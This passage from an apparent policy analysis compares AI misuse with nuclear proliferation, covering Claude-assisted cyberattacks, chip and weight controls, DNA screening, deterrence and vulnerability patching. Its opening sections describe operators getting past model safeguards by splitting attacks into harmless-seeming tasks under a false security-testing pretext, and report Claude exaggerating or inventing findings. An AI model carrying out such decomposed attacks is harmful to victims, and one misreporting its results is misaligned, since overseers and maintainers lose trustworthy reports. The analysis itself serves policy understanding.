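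Human operators chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small tasks for many copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless alone, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence services. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

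Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That figure measures the model's share of the labour, and the human operators still chose the victims and made every decision to go further. The attackers relied mostly on freely available security tools, so AI replaced their labour more than it gave them new techniques.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The attacks succeeded against only a handful of the 30 targets, but for a spy agency, getting into one important ministry may justify the whole effort.

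### Criminals, students and a lone activist

By August 2026 this way of working had spread well beyond one state-sponsored group. Anthropic describes several later cases in its September 2026 misuse report:

- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another case they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. After breaching a software supplier, one affiliate extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.
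- A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, using Claude through access keys stolen from paying customers. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, then built a website where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. It had AI searching for flaws around the clock, and in one month the search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment.
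- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software recognised the group's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote them until it no longer did.

Another criminal, who had previously robbed hotel booking companies, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach it failed. Unlike plutonium, restricted AI models are at least exposed to theft over the internet.

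The attackers in these cases used stolen passwords, fake emails and unpatched software, as attackers did before AI, but they worked faster and against more victims. None used a Mythos or Fable model, and none relied on a wholly new kind of attack. Anthropic also found that more automation did not always mean more harm. In several of the most serious cases, a person directed every step.

### Who has gained the most?

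In its summary of the report, CyberScoop wrote that AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. Anthropic's own claim is almost as strong. It argues that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main difference between the two groups.

The cases support a weaker conclusion, that individuals and small groups have probably gained the most relative to what they could do before, because a lone activist, unlike an intelligence service, never had a team. For gangs, attacks have mostly become cheaper. A ransom is worth no more than before, but if an attack takes hours rather than weeks, smaller companies become worth attacking. States have gained speed and labour, and may well have gained more than Anthropic can see, since a capable government can run models on its own computers.

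But the attackers still weren't equally capable. The Russian group had malicious programs for Windows, Android and iPhones and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from an African government agency, whereas the activist got in largely through poorly secured websites. The smaller attackers weren't all beginners, either. One of the Chinese students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic's heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" is therefore too strong. The cases show that people with some skill no longer need a large organisation, but they are weaker evidence about people with no skill.

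Access to strong models will affect how long this lasts. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks. The gap later narrowed, but before Mythos Preview's jump.

### Why a cyberattack is unlike a nuclear explosion

In one respect, cyber capability spreads much more easily than a bomb. An attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and access to an AI model, none of which is scarce. Unlike a bomb, which uses up its fissile material when it explodes, an exploit can be copied at almost no cost and reused on every machine with the same flaw until the owners patch it.

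Cyberattacks usually do far less severe damage than nuclear weapons. A company can replace its machines and restore its files from backups, and a bank can correct its records, although this may take weeks and be very expensive. Backups don't always help. Nobody can make stolen medical files or records of people's political opinions secret again, and the French-speaking activist corrupted one victim's backups so that restoring them would have let the attacker back in. Both of these harms are still much less severe than the loss of a city.

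To kill large numbers of people, an attacker who had taken over computers would still have to reach the equipment that controls physical machinery, understand it well enough to make it dangerous, and defeat the separate safety systems. Shutting down a power station's office network, for example, doesn't necessarily stop the power. Even if the attacker did all this, many deaths would usually require a long outage, or the staff and emergency services to fail as well. Mythos Preview succeeded in AISI's industrial exercise, which suggests that AI can help with some of these steps, but the exercise was a simulation with no defenders.

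A broad attack could be much worse than an attack on one organisation. If most of a country's hospitals or banks shared a flaw, an attacker could disable them together, and each would find it harder to get help. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that models like Mythos Preview could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security, but he thinks AI is currently best compared to cars, aeroplanes and medicines, which can kill many people if someone makes or uses them badly. He reserves the comparison with nuclear materials for future systems that might threaten humanity.

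The evidence for cyber uplift is stronger than for biological uplift, mainly because it is easier to collect. Researchers can let a model attack a copy of real software thousands of times, and a computer can check whether each attack succeeded. Testing a biological weapon this way would be unethical, and even tests with harmless substitutes take weeks of work by hand. Cyberattacks are also common, and they leave traces on victims' machines and in AI companies' records. As a result, we know much less about how AI affects the danger of biological attacks, even though they are more likely to kill millions of people.

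## Does AI have anything that can be controlled like enriched uranium?

Governments have kept nuclear weapons out of private hands mainly by controlling one ingredient, fissile material. The same approach could work for AI-enabled attacks if they also depend on something that governments can withhold. The main candidates are the chips that models run on, the models' weights and, for biological weapons, made-to-order DNA.

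A good chokepoint is scarce and easy to detect. It also helps if each attack uses it up, so that an attacker has to get more for the next one. Above all, an attack must be impossible without it. Fissile material meets all four conditions, but each of the other candidates fails at least one.

| | Is it scarce? | Can outsiders detect it? | Does use consume it? | Can an attacker do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
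| Fissile material | Yes | Yes, even in tiny traces | Yes | No |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes, for now | Large clusters, but hardly a single server | No | Not to train a frontier model, but often to run a model |
| Model weights | Only until someone publishes or steals them | Hardly | No | Yes, if another model is good enough |
| Made-to-order DNA | No, but most buyers depend on a supplier | When someone orders it | No, laboratories can copy it | For some germs |

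### The case for chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so outsiders can find the buildings. Regulators can count the chips, and suppliers can refuse to sell them to particular buyers. Very few companies are involved in making them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest details. Training also requires data and algorithms, but these are information and much easier to copy.

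Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Under their plan, a seller would need a licence identifying the chips and the buyer, and the authorities would learn of every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres, install tamper-evident cameras and confirm that owners had destroyed old chips. Satellites would look for undeclared sites.

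Unlike uranium, chips could also help enforce the rules that govern them. A chip can estimate its location from the time that signals take to reach it from known places. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country. A chip could also be designed to stop working unless it regularly received a new authorisation code, or to connect only to chips on an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that some smugglers would get round these features, and expect only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

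Their main evidence that chips matter is a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. The correlation is good evidence that developers who use more computing power get better models. But it doesn't show that a given ability will always need the same amount, and the amount needed falls quickly.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

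*Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people who had worked with the server maker Super Micro with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They had allegedly used fake equipment to fool an American inspector. In October a consultant to the company pleaded guilty to his part in a scheme to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers (MLex, *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*). A server's case looks the same whatever is inside it, but a nuclear inspector can measure the radiation from a sample, so fake equipment is less likely to fool a nuclear inspector.

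Chips can also reach China through several sales that appear ordinary. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

A Chinese company may not need to import chips, because it can rent them in another country and use them over the internet, whereas a country can't build a bomb with uranium that stays abroad. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with a new export rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under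 an American arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule covers chips for running models as well as for training them, but exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely routes for smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The CBS findings suggest that this exemption could be a weakness, because a company with an American address can have Chinese owners. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers, and the rule's effectiveness depends heavily on how well they do so.

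While the Bureau of Industry and Security was restricting rented chips, it was making direct sales easier. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusing licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. This suggests that the government does not see these chips as comparable to bomb material.

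China is also building up its own chip industry (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). If it succeeds, American controls will have only delayed China. Nuclear suppliers faced a similar problem once Pakistan could make its own centrifuges.

American chip policy is mostly about competition with China, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states. They hoped China would help, as the Soviet Union had helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Current rules could slow a rival's AI industry while hardly affecting a private attacker, who needs far fewer chips.

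### How many chips are dangerous?

The IAEA defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kilograms, and we can work out a similar figure for chips. The US government's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, but 10²⁶ calculations is still a convenient benchmark for a large training run.

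An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Suppose that it manages 40% of that in practice:

*10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for one chip*

This is about 2.9 million days, so the developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. If each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, all of them would cost about $1.2 billion. The servers in the Super Micro case would hold about 60,000 chips at that price, enough for two such training runs at once. Smuggling on that scale could matter a great deal to a state's AI programme.

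Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A single server with eight H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold it. The dangerous quantity is therefore about 29,000 chips for training and eight for running a large model.

Smaller models need even less hardware. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on one high-end gaming graphics card matched the test scores of the best models from 6 to 12 months before. Small models may do better on standard tests than in real work, but stopping people from running them would still mean controlling ordinary gaming computers.

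Failing to intercept a shipment of chips also has longer-lasting effects than failing to intercept a shipment of plutonium, because the same chips can train one model after another and may stay useful for years.

### What nuclear inspectors could teach AI inspectors

According to *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026), nuclear verification takes two main forms, which writers on AI often mix up. IAEA inspections check that a country's civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. Arms-control verification lets countries check whether others are keeping an agreement, such as a limit on missiles. An AI version of the IAEA might look for missing chips or secret training runs in declared data centres. An AI arms-control agreement might let the United States and China each check that the other was not training models above an agreed size.

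Arms-control checks can be very intrusive. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory, checking what came out. These inspections might be a good model for AI chips, because few factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors who counted chips as they left the factory would at least know how many they had to find later.

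Inspectors would need to do more than count chips, because the same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next. A nuclear inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but an inspector at a data centre would need records of what the chips had been doing. Those records may contain trade secrets and customers' private data. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the data centre had followed the rules. They call the idea speculative, and both sides would first have to trust the AI system.

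Panda and McKeon describe the IAEA's purpose as "timely detection" of the loss of significant quantities of nuclear material, so the agency doesn't try to account for every gram. They also warn against designing verification around the worst case. By that standard, inspectors could lose track of a few hundred chips and still catch a secret training run that needed 29,000. But they could not stop someone from running a stolen or published model, because eight missing chips would be enough to run one.

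Panda and McKeon think that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same with AI. They advise doing the technical work early, even if an agreement looks unlikely. Cold War history supports this. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but the treaty did not take effect until 1990. In 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, which helped settle a long argument over whether their methods were accurate enough.

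### Copying a model

If a thief takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, the owner can discover the loss by weighing what is left, but a similar check would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original stays where it was. A one-terabyte file takes just over two hours to send over a fast office connection, and the recipient can make any number of further copies.

The large size of the weights file helps defenders a little. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a thief would need more time and be easier to notice. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies can realistically protect their weights from well-funded terrorists and from their own staff, but not from the most capable states. Protecting weights from those states could take years and would require companies to exclude many of the foreign researchers they depend on.

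They think publishing a model could be far more dangerous than a rival superpower stealing it, because publication would let terrorists use it too. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a model is published, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing models that are as good as expert virologists, but choosing a test for this would be difficult. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test by April 2025, and an open-weight model a year behind would have reached that level by the spring of 2026. Yet models of that generation gave beginners little or no help in Active Site's laboratory. A ban based on the written test would therefore cover models that may not be very dangerous, and it might already be too late to enforce.

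Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best models depend on what researchers measure. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. AISI estimated a lag of 6 to 10 months for cyber tasks. Both estimates predate Claude Mythos Preview. The lag could also change if open-weight developers stopped publishing their strongest models, or if a leading company started publishing its own.

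Even if nobody publishes a frontier model, its abilities become cheaper to reproduce. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $4.4 million after three years and about $550,000 after five, even if chips got no cheaper. In March 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of using a model at a given level of performance was falling even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task, with a median of 50. These rates may not last, but even much slower progress would soon make a fixed training limit such as 10²⁶ calculations out of date.

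Enriching uranium became cheaper too, partly because centrifuges use only a few per cent of the electricity that the older method needed. But this took decades, and it didn't reduce the amount of uranium in a bomb. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that the key difference between AI and nuclear technology is how fast AI spreads, and that treaties may be too slow to keep up. Chip controls are more useful for gaining time than for keeping a capability rare permanently. Some researchers call the time before a new capability becomes widely available an *adaptation buffer*, because society can use it to prepare.

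### What happened to controls on software

Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have "fared far worse" than controls on physical goods. He wrote in June, after the US government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Governments' two best-known earlier attempts to control dangerous software, encryption and spyware, mostly support his claim.

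In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years but never charged him. The restrictions on software did not apply to printed books, so his supporters published PGP's code on paper, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

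Most American companies could export only encryption with short keys, which are easier to guess. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using spare computing time at his institutions. The government gave up most of the restrictions in 2000, when foreign companies were already selling strong encryption. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weakened encryption.

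The controls did keep strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years, which probably made spying easier. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* adds that the lawsuits of the 1990s settled that governments can control code as an export. That slightly overstates the outcome, because the government relaxed the rules before the courts had finally decided how far free speech protects code. Even with the legal power to control software, a government may be unable to stop people from copying it.

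Spyware was a harder problem, because tools for breaking into computers resemble tools for protecting them. In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, added rules on *intrusion software* to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The definition covered software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs. Members agreed to control the products that create, deliver or operate such software.

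When the United States proposed its own version in 2015, security companies and researchers protested that it would also cover the tools they used to test defences. It might have required a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a flaw. The government withdrew the proposal and negotiated exemptions, which the group adopted in 2017. The United States did not issue its rule until 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement. Meanwhile, spyware companies kept selling to abusive governments, in some cases from countries outside the group.

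European authorities have made some use of the rules against spyware companies. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged former managers of FinFisher with selling to Turkey without a licence. Governments can therefore use export controls to punish an established company with offices and managers, but the controls are much less useful against someone who puts a program on the internet for free.

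Sherman's conclusion therefore applies very well to open-weight models. It applies less well to a model that stays on its developer's servers, because its customers, unlike buyers of encryption software, never receive a copy. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* likewise distinguishes frontier models from software that people can download and copy.

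Controlling a hosted model still achieves little if customers can get the same help from another company. The US government lifted its June restrictions within three weeks, and Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that they were hard to keep because comparable models were available elsewhere.

### Ordering DNA

Biology has a physical step that governments could control more easily. Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence needs actual DNA, and most laboratories order it from specialised companies. In *DNA synthesis screening*, these companies use software to compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and toxins. If an order matches, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

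Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the closest equivalent to controlling fissile material in either biological or cyber misuse. The attacker needs a physical product that AI can't supply, and usually has to get it from someone else. Screening also works whichever model the attacker has used, including an open-weight model with no safeguards. Like the restrictions on bomb-grade uranium, it puts little burden on honest people, because very few of them have any reason to order the genes of smallpox or the 1918 influenza virus.

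Made-to-order DNA is still a weaker chokepoint than uranium. It is cheap, and a laboratory can copy a small sample many times. Some dangerous germs exist in nature or in laboratory collections, so an attacker could try to get them without ordering DNA. Aum Shinrikyo obtained its anthrax bacteria that way. Screening DNA orders helps most against viruses that are otherwise very hard to get. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, which bypass the supplier's checks unless the manufacturer builds in screening.

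Screening coverage is also incomplete. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen their orders, estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A buyer can look for a company outside the consortium, and even companies that screen make mistakes. When researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in 2023, 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. Turning the fragments into a virus takes considerable skill, but the result is still alarming because screening is supposed to be a main line of defence.

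AI could make screening harder by redesigning dangerous proteins so that their genes no longer resemble known ones. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that screening software had missed many such designs. After its developers improved it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. Unlike developers of open-weight models, DNA suppliers can update their defences after a product has reached the market.

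At the start of 2026 no federal law required American companies to screen DNA orders, although the government had by then spent more than three years writing and rewriting its controls on AI chips. A 2024 policy would have required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening for the EU in December 2025. Uranium's physical properties make it easier to control than DNA, but a government could close much of this gap by requiring every supplier to screen orders, as the careful ones already do.

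Cyberattacks have no equivalent of the DNA order. The only supplier that can ask attackers what they are doing is the company that hosts their AI model. If attackers can download a good enough model, they don't need a supplier, and stopping the attack depends on the target's defences and the attackers' fear of getting caught.

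## Can deterrence and defence stop AI-enabled attacks?

No country can stop a large nuclear attack once the missiles are in the air, so nuclear powers rely on deterrence, the threat to strike back. That threat means little to many of the private attackers AI might help. Defence can do more against them than against missiles, but protecting people from a disease takes much longer than repairing software.

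### Whom retaliation deters

Retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim can tell who attacked, the attacker has something to lose, and the victim can still strike it after the attack. Both superpowers met these conditions during the Cold War. Radar and satellites could trace a missile to the country that launched it, and that country's leaders stood to lose their cities and their own lives. Submarines hidden at sea could fire back even if every base on land had been destroyed. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting defences against missiles, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

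| Attacker | Can the victim identify it? | Does it have much to lose? | Can the victim reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state with missiles | Within minutes | Yes | Yes |
| A state using hackers or germs | Often, but it may take months | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal gang abroad | Sometimes | Yes | Only if the host government helps |
| An anonymous individual | Perhaps never | Usually | Only once identified |
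| A group that wants to die | Often, since it may claim the attack | No | Yes, but the threat has little effect |

Identifying a biological attacker can take years. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI spent much of its effort on the wrong scientist. It did not publicly name Bruce Ivins as the attacker until 2008, after he had killed himself. An outbreak caused by people may also look natural. When anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed bad meat, and outside scientists could not confirm the leak until the 1990s.

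Investigators are usually better at identifying who carried out a cyberattack than a biological attack, but hackers can plant false clues. The Russian hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics made their program look North Korean. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* warns that difficulty identifying the real attacker could be destabilising, presumably because a government might retaliate against the wrong country. AI companies' records can help, as they did when Anthropic traced a spying campaign to a group it considers Chinese, but companies have no such records when attackers run open-weight models on their own computers.

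Attackers often face little punishment even when they are correctly identified. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia eight months later, and American prosecutors eventually charged six officers, who were safe in Russia. No government was willing to start a war over the attack. States therefore have good reason to fear retaliation for a cyberattack that kills thousands of people, but much less for theft, spying or temporary disruption. They have a further reason to avoid contagious germs, which could spread back to their own people.

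Governments can also deter some private groups indirectly, by threatening the states that shelter them. The United States overthrew the Taliban in 2001 for harbouring al-Qaeda. A government that expects to be blamed for attacks launched from its territory has a reason to prevent them, so even rival states have a common interest in stopping such attacks. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in a long-running dialogue consider whether their countries could work together to prevent these groups from misusing AI. But threatening states does not deter a loner who has told nobody about his plans, because no government is sheltering him.

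A good defence can also deter people, because fewer will attempt an attack they expect to fail. The defender doesn't need to know who they are, and the defence may deter even people who are willing to die, since they still want to succeed.

### Finding flaws is now the easy part

An AI model that finds a flaw in a browser is as useful to the browser's maker as to an attacker. The maker has some advantages: it has the original code, it can search for flaws before releasing a new version, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. But defenders have to protect every entry point, while an attacker needs only one, as the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) points out.

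AI can help defenders find large numbers of software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, mostly in their own software, within roughly a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

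Open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain, was a harder case. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and by 22 May 2026 its serious flaws had got this far:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

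The last figure was low partly because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw's finder publishes it, and most of that time had not yet passed. Maintainers were also overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been repaired and that Anthropic would not release the details.

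The gap between findings and fixes had widened by November. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's list had grown to 37,966 findings, of which it marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the company had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

These numbers make the programme look worse than it is. Many of the findings are still unchecked, and some will turn out to be harmless. The list also leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). The number of repairs is uncertain too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's dashboard claimed 421 repairs in September while its detailed list showed 202. By late November the company's figure was 629, according to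 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Even 629 is less than 2% of the findings.

More vulnerability reports don't always improve security. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Volunteers have to read exaggerated reports before dismissing them, which leaves less time for real repairs. Companies that control their own code repair flaws faster. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker public model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic accordingly promises to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

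### A repair protects only those who install it

Attackers can study a published repair to work out what was wrong, so users who haven't installed it may be in more danger than before. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to repair flaws that attackers were known to be using. The data are from February, before Mythos Preview. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation*, Verizon's 2026 report found a median of 43 days, and a fall from 38% to 26% in the share of organisations fully repairing such flaws. The medians probably differ because the companies measured different flaws and organisations. ThreatCluster puts the average time from a flaw's publication to its first use in an attack at about eight hours. Even if the true average is ten times longer, it is less than a tenth of the shorter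 median repair time.

AI can write a software fix in minutes, but a hospital still has to check that the update won't stop its scanners from working, and it can't restart some machines whenever it likes. Rushing this work can also cause failures. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and others within days of one another. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, took this as a sign that rushed fixes were breaking things. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that fixes caused every outage.

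The growing number of software flaws makes defence harder. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the number published in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Attackers have used a steady share of about 1.4%, so the number of dangerous flaws would rise from about 670 to about 1,400. But a VulnCheck researcher cited in Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) says that AI has so far helped research more than attacks. Of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding, it knows of only two that attackers have used.

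Keeping a flaw secret until its repair is ready has also become harder. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, before the repair was public. In response to faster discovery, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the usual 90-day wait before disclosure to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. This is probably right, since others may find the same flaw in the meantime, but it puts more pressure on the volunteers who were already asking for more time.

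Rich organisations can pay to reduce some of their risk from AI-enabled attacks. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair the flaws that Mythos found, according to Hendrix and Faler. Schools and small-town hospitals can't afford to do that. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls such places "trailing-edge organizations", because they depend on old software and have too few security staff. They were always easy to attack, and cheaper attacks now make more of them worthwhile targets.

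The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and perhaps defenders later. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) similarly expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever, after a "critical window of risk". Nobody knows how long that window will last. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs in November that the surge in repairs had peaked, while a senior security official at Anthropic warned the same month that the worst was still to come. Meanwhile, organisations can take precautions that don't depend on any single repair, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping good logs. This advice is old, but the attackers in Anthropic's misuse reports still relied mostly on old methods.

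### Why biological defence is slower

A software company can send a repair to a billion machines overnight at almost no cost, but workers have to make a vaccine dose by dose, ship it, often keep it cold, and inject it into people who may not want it. Victims of a cyberattack can also restore lost data from backups, while deaths from a biological attack are permanent.

Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of the eleven months needed to develop Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Moderna settled on the design about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until 18 December, by which time the official death toll was about 1.7 million worldwide. Better AI could have saved at most two days of design, though it might also help to plan trials and run factories. It can't make an immune system respond faster,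 and a trial still has to wait until enough people have caught the disease to show whether the vaccine works.

AI could help defenders more before an attack than after it. For example, it could help design vaccines or drugs that work against whole families of viruses, a difficult task, and researchers could test and stockpile them in advance. Governments already stockpile treatments and vaccines for some known threats. The United States keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, as well as antibiotics against anthrax. But an attacker could choose or engineer a different germ, so defences that work against any germ are especially valuable.

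Early detection is one defence against a biological attack. Laboratories can read all the genetic material in a sewage sample and look for anything unfamiliar, and AI could help sort through the results. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak two weeks sooner means responding when about one twenty-fifth as many people have caught it (2^(14/3) ≈ 25). But this method can detect an outbreak only after people are infected, and an attacker could release a germ in several cities at once.

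Protective equipment and clean air could help even before anyone identifies the germ. A well-fitted respirator filters out airborne viruses and bacteria, and reusable ones can be stored for years. Better ventilation and filters remove germs from indoor air. Some researchers also hope to use far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills germs but barely penetrates skin, although they are still studying its effects on indoor air. None of this requires a breakthrough in AI, but buying respirators and refitting buildings takes years.

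Defenders do have one advantage against biological attacks, which is more time to act. A malicious program can spread around the world in hours, while an epidemic usually takes weeks. A biological attacker also has to obtain materials and do laboratory work first, which gives suppliers and police a chance to notice.

### The case for resilience

Because a dangerous capability gets cheaper to reproduce every year, some researchers want policy to concentrate on adapting to it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent.

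In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner distinguishes controlling the most advanced models of the day from controlling a fixed level of ability. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so governments can find the few companies making them. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack, and the cost of such a model falls over time. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

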